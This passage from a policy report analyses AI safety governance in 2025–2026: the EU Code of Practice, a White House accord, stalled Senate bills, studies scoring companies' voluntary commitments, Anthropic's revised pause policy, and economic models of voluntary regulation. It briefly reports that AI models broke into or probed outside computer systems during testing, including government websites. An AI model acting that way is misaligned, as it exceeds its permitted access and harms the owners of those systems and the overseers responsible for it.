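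These duties are broad, and a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is hard to audit as it stands, for the same reasons the early safety frameworks were. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it with companies and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a safety framework, defining in advance which risks they will accept, and reporting to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

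Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt Meta from the Act. Meta must show compliance in some other way and may face more questions from the AI Office. This arrangement is a useful middle position between soft law and hard law because the Commission can revise the Code as testing methods improve without reopening the Act, while the Act prevents companies from abandoning their duties altogether.

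The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception allows the requirement to begin before there are enough evaluators, but it also gives companies some incentive not to search thoroughly.

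The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year the Office could advise companies but not fine them, and it said it would treat signatories still putting the Code into practice as acting in good faith. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are in a different part of the Act.

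The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This comes close to the power to stop a release, the last of the steps described earlier. None of the three state laws includes such a power. The EU's sanctions are much stronger than those in Illinois, but it does not require an annual audit as Illinois does.

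### The White House accord and its deadlines

The US federal government has kept to voluntary arrangements throughout 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order that, as Defense One (2026) reported, encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and the administration withdrew a more demanding version of the order two weeks before the signing, after complaints from industry. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

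Over the summer and in September, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems during testing. OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. The administration responded with the accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

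Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
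3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Large companies commonly organise their financial controls in a similar way. The arrangement has an advantage over a bare promise to test models, because somebody is responsible for noticing failures and reporting them to somebody else. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could find that a weak control works as intended. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. In Illinois, by contrast, outsiders will at least see a redacted version.

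The accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies will carry out the steps whether or not the law requires them. Like the 2023 White House commitments, it names no date or event that would start the process of codifying them.

At first the accord had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last deadline is softer because each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external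 auditor*, which carries a Reuters report.

This order is a little odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need the standards that the auditors will presumably use. An early start could help if the auditors point out standards that are too vague to test, but it could also lead a company and its auditor to settle the criteria between themselves. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date so far without a completed audit.

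The people at the table described the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as evidence that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

### The Senate talks of September 2026

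Binding federal rules looked possible for a few weeks in September. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

The senators published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms Reuters obtained from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override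 state AI laws.

This draft would have moved directly from voluntary commitments to a power to stop releases. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The question of who runs the tests is hard to postpone, because a power to block unsafe models depends on having a tester that both the government and the courts trust to identify them.

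By 16 September, Congress had almost run out of time to act before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had no agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

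Other senators tried to bypass the talks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote on their own AI bill. Two more senators asked the Senate to pass bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. In mid-September, Republican John Kennedy tried and failed to pass the AI Emergency Button Act this way. The Express Tribune (2026) describes it as a "kill switch" bill in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*.

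Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried the same procedure on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord at the White House. His bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, covers government access to models before their release. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected. The two failures show how easily one senator can stop a bill that has no agreed text and no time left for debate. They don't show that most senators oppose binding rules, because the procedure doesn't count votes.

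### Who wants binding audits

OpenAI supports mandatory audits at both the state and federal levels. It endorsed Illinois' SB 315, and in September it backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI also published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. OpenAI calls the process by which state laws add up to a national standard "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company has an obvious interest in keeping the three states' requirements similar because it already has to meet them all, but its support may still be sincere.

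Anthropic has gone further in its voluntary commitments. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the commitment the same day. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

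The pledges soon led to a lawsuit in which four paying users of AI chatbots alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, as Lau and colleagues recount. Whatever a court decides, the claim points to a weakness of voluntary restraint, which is that competitors who agree to hold back, however sincerely, may have to defend the agreement in court. A company faces less of this risk when a statute requires it to hold back.

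The administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach when the White House presented the accord. The administration has also opposed state regulation, and in December 2025 an executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would replace state rules. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court unless Congress clearly gave the commission the power to set it.

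In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other civil society groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding safety standards written by public authorities. They said that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The Illinois law does not fully meet these demands, because it requires companies to be audited against frameworks they write themselves.

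The letter also asked Congress to let states go beyond any federal minimum, whereas the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill before January 2028 without its own audit requirement, the Illinois requirement could end before any company had completed an audit under it.

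## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

By the end of 2024, the companies that signed the White House commitments could document about half of what they had promised. Twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Several leading developers have since weakened their frameworks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from documents the companies chose to release, so it reveals little about promises they kept or broke in private.

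### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in what each of the sixteen signatories had published by 31 December 2024. They did not count press reports or leaks. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

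For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety" teams, which handle misuse and harm. The researchers checked whether each company named such a team and whether its documents showed the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

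The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple did worst at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing business better, although Inflection, one of those early signatories, scored only 37%.

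The scores also varied widely between commitments. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The average among the eight that do make them was 84%. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

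### What public documents can show

A company could score low without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about it because the details would help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much outsiders can confirm about security, which may be much less than the companies do. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

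A company can score highly without fully keeping its commitments, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 would earn the same points as one that started because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, listing what they did about each one. That would help outsiders judge what had changed, although someone would still have to check whether the report was true.

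### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because its deadline was the French summit in February 2025. A month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

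Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung did less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. xAI had published only a draft, which it replaced in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the promise, because three of the companies had largely done what they promised before they promised it. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

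The figures also overstate compliance, because the signatories had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk as well as publish a document. METR's later comparison found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, so perhaps nine of the twenty signatories kept the full commitment.

Most of the companies that missed the deadline have not caught up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed the same six as still having no framework. In mid-2026, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none.

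### Ratings of frameworks and transparency

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, also scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that most companies could promise much more without developing new practices. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which may have biased the scores.

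All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, a criterion that matters a great deal for audits. Seven also scored zero on internal audit.

The study graded written promises, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its safety test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

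The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares their grades with SaferAI's scores and with the grades from the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) presented in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

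| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | D | F | D | 16% |
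| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No framework |

Overall grades fell for four of the eight companies that have two, rose for one and stayed the same for three. This is a weak downward trend, and the grades depend heavily on the graders, who choose their own weightings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed out on credit for practices they have not made public. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their model weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

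Transparency scores fell more sharply. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies in 2025, including xAI and two Chinese developers. Several companies also declined to prepare their own reports that year, which tends to lower a score.

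But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. The big developers clustered in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, public ratings may stop companies from falling far behind their peers but give them little reason to lead.

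### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote in its first safety framework that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's old policy always contained an exception, which grew over time, according to GovAI. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

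The new text reverses the starting point. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
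- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The policy does not require a pause if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is roughly what Anthropic fears. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

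Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. In its longer explanation, the company adds that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could probably not build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

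Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the model weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. The old rule also gave the company a reason to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have severe consequences for the company.

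Critics replied that a promise people had relied on deserved more weight. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed the exception, but argued that it had still broken its word and made future cooperation between companies harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter, in the forum's discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said people had made career decisions because of the policy.

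Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that it easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. GovAI's researchers were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought it was better to change the commitment openly than to keep it and use the exception later, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

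Both sides have a good case, because the written policy allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments, while some of its staff described the policy as much firmer. The revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The summary in Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* mentions no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has redrawn them. That would be consistent with the Seoul text, but the promise would then constrain the company very little.

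The old policy had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse as a precaution, although its test results were ambiguous. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to users' attempts to bypass those safeguards. This is an insider's judgement, but the timing is consistent with it.

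A compliance audit would not have prevented Anthropic from changing its policy, because an auditor could have passed the company under the old policy on 23 February and under the new one on 24 February.

### How other developers revised their frameworks

A comparison by Stelling and colleagues shows that Google DeepMind weakened several parts of its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company had promised that it "will" update its safety cases, but now says that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an auditor could no longer tell from the framework whose approval to look for.

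The new version also lets Google DeepMind justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. Meta and Anthropic have used similar comparisons. If one company lowers its standards, this could lower the baseline for every company that measures itself against it. However, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models that the company uses internally.

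OpenAI has dropped at least one useful commitment. The first version of its framework set up a dedicated team effort to find categories of risk it was not yet tracking. No company now makes a firm promise to do this. OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without their safety advisory group. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors.

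### Voluntary incident reports

The White House signatories also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a documented arrangement to give the US government non-public information. Nine of the sixteen signatories could show that they shared information with other companies.

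The testing incidents that preceded the White House accord in 2026 were a harder test of voluntary reporting. Companies made embarrassing disclosures, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting. But only the companies know how many incidents they had, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that disclosed three incidents had three or thirty.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how late a voluntary report is. They would need to know when the model acted, when the company noticed, and when it told the people affected, and the company can leave out any of these dates. The deadlines in the California and New York laws at least define "late" for critical incidents. An auditor with access to a company's logs could then check the dates and whether anything was missing.

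### Why companies miss their commitments

A company may fail to meet a commitment because it never meant to keep it, because the wording was too vague, because keeping it became too great a disadvantage once rivals moved ahead, or because the company learned something that made the commitment look mistaken. Requiring audits would help with some of these causes much more than others.

Of the reasons a company might break a commitment, bad faith is the hardest to prove. A breach is most suspicious when the promise was easy to keep and had a clear deadline. The Seoul promise to publish a framework, for example, required no scientific breakthrough. Even so, a signatory that missed the deadline might have changed its business or stopped building frontier models. An auditor would have added little, because anyone could see that the framework had not been published. The promise lacked a penalty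 for breaking it. Audits are more useful against bad faith when the breach is hidden, such as when a company claims to guard its model weights and does not.

Vague commitments are hard for anyone to assess, including auditors. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and the researchers cite ambiguous wording as a main reason. They could not say, for instance, what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy. An audit requirement helps only if it also requires someone to define the terms before the audit begins.

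Anthropic says it dropped its commitment to pause mainly because pausing would put it at a disadvantage while rivals continued. Auditing Anthropic alone would not have slowed those rivals, and a company required to follow its own framework could still rewrite it. A minimum standard for every frontier developer would address the problem more directly. Audits could still help, because Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, and credible audits of those competitors would be a good source of that evidence.

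An audit duty may do harm if it holds a company to a rule the company has learned was wrong. For example, an auditor enforcing Anthropic's old three-month testing interval would have rewarded rushed tests. Companies therefore need a way to change their rules openly. Stelling and colleagues suggest a public log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. They note that Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

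When companies weaken a commitment, they have an interest in saying that they did so because of something they learned, so the timing of a change is often better evidence of the reason for it than the company's explanation. Anthropic expected to reach soon the levels at which its old commitments would have become most demanding, and it rewrote its policy before it reached them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them.

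## How companies change their promises when regulation approaches

When a company changes its promises also depends on what it expects legislators to do. If it expects a law, it may voluntarily adopt a similar standard to prevent the law, or a weaker standard in the hope that legislators lose interest. If a promise is about to become enforceable, the company may scale it back. Economists have studied companies' voluntary adoption of standards since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control. The clearest recent evidence of companies scaling back promises comes from the EU's code on disinformation.

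### Volunteering under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a firm that can either accept a voluntary standard or refuse it and risk a law. In the simplest version, the firm accepts if:

> cost of the voluntary standard ≤ probability of a law × cost of the law

Suppose a law would cost an AI developer $100 million, and the developer sees a 60% chance that the legislature will pass it if the developer refuses to adopt a voluntary standard. Refusing has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer would accept a standard that costs $40 million. Then an election cuts the chance of a law to 30%. Refusing now has an expected cost of only $30 million, so the developer rejects the same standard, even though its models are as dangerous as before. To get the developer to accept, the government would have to weaken the standard until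 it cost no more than $30 million.

Even a small chance of a law can lead a company to make a modest promise. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, model a firm and a regulator bargaining over how strict a standard should be. If costs rise with the square of strictness, a 36% chance of a law is enough for the firm to accept up to 60% of what the law would demand, and a 9% chance is enough for it to accept up to 30%.

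The probability in this rule is the chance of a law *if the firm refuses*, so a firm has no reason to volunteer to avoid a law that will arrive anyway. The Illinois audit duty, for example, begins in 2028 however well developers behave before then. It gives them a reason to prepare, but not to make voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding it.

Companies can also abandon existing promises when the threat of regulation falls. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, because the money is already spent. A developer that pays for outside testing of every new AI model can stop at any time, so it has reason to weigh the cost against the threat of regulation again whenever the politics change. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, one of its stated reasons was that the political climate had turned against regulation. This is consistent with the model, although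 the company gave other reasons too.

The simple rule leaves out customers and courts. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, includes both and finds that a firm may volunteer without any threat of regulation if buyers will pay more for a safer product or if the firm would have to pay for the harm it causes. The market works poorly for credence goods, whose safety buyers cannot judge even after repeated use. Food with pesticide residue is a standard example. The catastrophic risks of AI look similar, since nobody can tell from using a chatbot how well its developer guards the model weights. If so, voluntary commitments in AI depend more on the threat of a law than they do in markets where customers notice bad quality. Segerson adds that the government must be prepared to carry out the threat if the voluntary approach fails.

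When many firms are involved, each is tempted to let the others volunteer. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms will still take part when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax. An industry-wide threat should therefore lead to roughly the kind of partial agreement seen in Seoul, where some companies published frameworks and others did not.

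### Volunteering a little to head off a stricter law

Segerson assumes that a firm cannot escape a law by doing less than the law would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett dropped that assumption in 2000. In their account, firms know what a political campaign for a law would cost and volunteer just enough to make the campaign not worth running.

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) gives a version simple enough to work through. A campaign group must spend money to get a bill introduced, and the bill passes with some probability. The more the industry has already done, the less the group would gain from the law. Suppose the law would cost the industry $100 million, costs rise with the square of strictness, and a campaign costs the group a tenth of what the full standard is worth to it.

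| Chance that the bill passes | Smallest promise that stops the campaign, as a share of the law's standard | Cost of that promise | Average cost of waiting | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | $0 | $0, because nobody campaigns | Nothing |
| 15% | 33% | $11 million | $15 million | Volunteers a third |
| 50% | 80% | $64 million | $50 million | Waits and takes its chances |
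| 90% | 89% | $79 million | $90 million | Volunteers most of it |

For example, suppose a campaign has a 15% chance of winning a law that imposes the full standard. If the industry has already done a third of the work, the law would add only the remaining two thirds. A 15% chance of gaining two thirds is worth a tenth of the full standard to the group. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the group does not campaign.

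In this example, voluntary effort rises, disappears and then returns as the bill becomes more likely to pass. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that a greater probability of regulation can either increase or reduce volunteering. This conflicts with a common view that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) attributes that view to several scholars. Lyon and Maxwell also find that firms may volunteer more, as a kind of insurance, when they are unsure how easily campaigners could organise. They offer this to explain why American companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration flatly opposed mandatory cuts.

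Heading off a law can benefit the public. In the 15% row, the public gets a third of the standard for certain instead of a small chance of the whole, which is better on average. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator puts less effort into a law when the firm has already volunteered something, because there is less left to gain. Early volunteering still leaves society better off if legislation was the regulator's only tool, but worse off if the regulator could have used the threat of a law to negotiate a stronger agreement, because volunteering weakens that threat.

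Companies volunteer in both models, so a promise alone is not evidence of why a company made it. The best test would be to compare what companies offer as a bill's chances of passing rise from slight to about even while its text stays the same. A company accepting a standard to avoid a law, as in Segerson and Miceli's model, should offer more as the bill gains support. A company trying to head off the law may offer less, because stopping the campaign for it now costs more than waiting. Comparing the promise with the bill also helps, since a company heading off a law will usually promise less than the bill requires.

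Events in September 2026 came fairly close to testing whether AI companies make voluntary promises to head off laws. While senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models, six companies signed the White House accord, which has no legal force. Signing a promise weaker than the pending bill fits that motive. However, Congress had almost run out of time before the companies signed, and they also had to respond to several embarrassing testing incidents. OpenAI backed a mandatory federal audit the same month, which would be odd if it wanted no law at all, though it might still have hoped to avoid a stricter one.

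### What happened to the EU's disinformation code

In both models, the company weighs its promise against a law that somebody else writes. A law can instead hold a company to its own promises, as California's SB 53 does with developers' frameworks, so that each ambitious sentence carries a legal risk. Suppose a company promises to answer every outside expert's objection within 14 days, and expects to manage it 95% of the time. A late answer causes some embarrassment while the promise is voluntary, but becomes a possible violation once the promise is enforceable. The company can remove that risk by promising to answer "promptly", even if it intends to work exactly as before.

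The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation was something like an experiment in how companies change their promises when regulation approaches. The voluntary agreement dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. The 2022 version has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and each signatory chooses which to adopt. The aim from the start was to bring the code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The signatories asked for this in January 2025, and the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* dates the change to 1 July 2025.

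Joining the code is still voluntary. But independent auditors now check every year whether large platforms keep the commitments they signed, as Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) explains. If the auditors report a failure, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations.

The platforms filed new lists of commitments in January 2025, just before the change. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these lists with those from 2022. It counts 132 measures, including four commitments that have no sub-measures.

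| Company | Services counted | Measures adopted, 2022 | Measures adopted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

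X is missing from the table because it had already left the code in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. The code's Transparency Centre describes only technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble when the code was converted. The commitments therefore narrowed almost entirely because platforms dropped measures, rather than because anyone rewrote them.

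The platforms mostly kept the measures about running the code and dropped those that would require them to spend money or give up control. Support for fact-checkers fell by 64% and support for researchers by 52%, while participation in the code's permanent task-force fell by only 5%. Every platform abandoned a commitment to fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data. Microsoft's advertising service also dropped a measure allowing outside auditors to verify its reports.

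Google and Microsoft withdrew from all their fact-checking commitments. Meta kept most of its own but warned that it might review them. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same, so if Meta withdrew, TikTok could too.

Two companies linked the cuts to the code's new status. Google reported that it had revised its commitments as the code was coming under the Act, and had withdrawn from those it considered irrelevant or impractical for its services. LinkedIn (2025) argued that many measures were out of proportion to its risks and hard to audit. It said that words such as "meaningful" depend on circumstances, but its auditors needed fixed limits. The Act itself requires platforms to do certain things "without undue delay", and LinkedIn had to turn this into a single time limit for every case, including emergencies. It also complained that its auditor reported trivial failures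 and that its managers had to deal with every resulting recommendation.

LinkedIn's explanation is unusually direct evidence that companies narrow their promises because of audits, but it is also convenient for LinkedIn. Democracy Reporting International calls the argument weak, because the code is often more detailed than the Act and includes indicators that platforms must report, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool. That is a fair reply on some measures, but an indicator only specifies which number a platform reports. An auditor still has to decide whether the number is good enough.

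LinkedIn's argument about risk is harder to accept. Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn rated the risk of election misinformation as high in its 2024 assessment, yet in its form LinkedIn describes the relevant "residual" risks as low. These ratings could both be true if the first covers the risk before safeguards and the second covers what remains after them. But LinkedIn had listed work with outside fact-checkers among those safeguards, and it had just withdrawn its promises about fact-checking.

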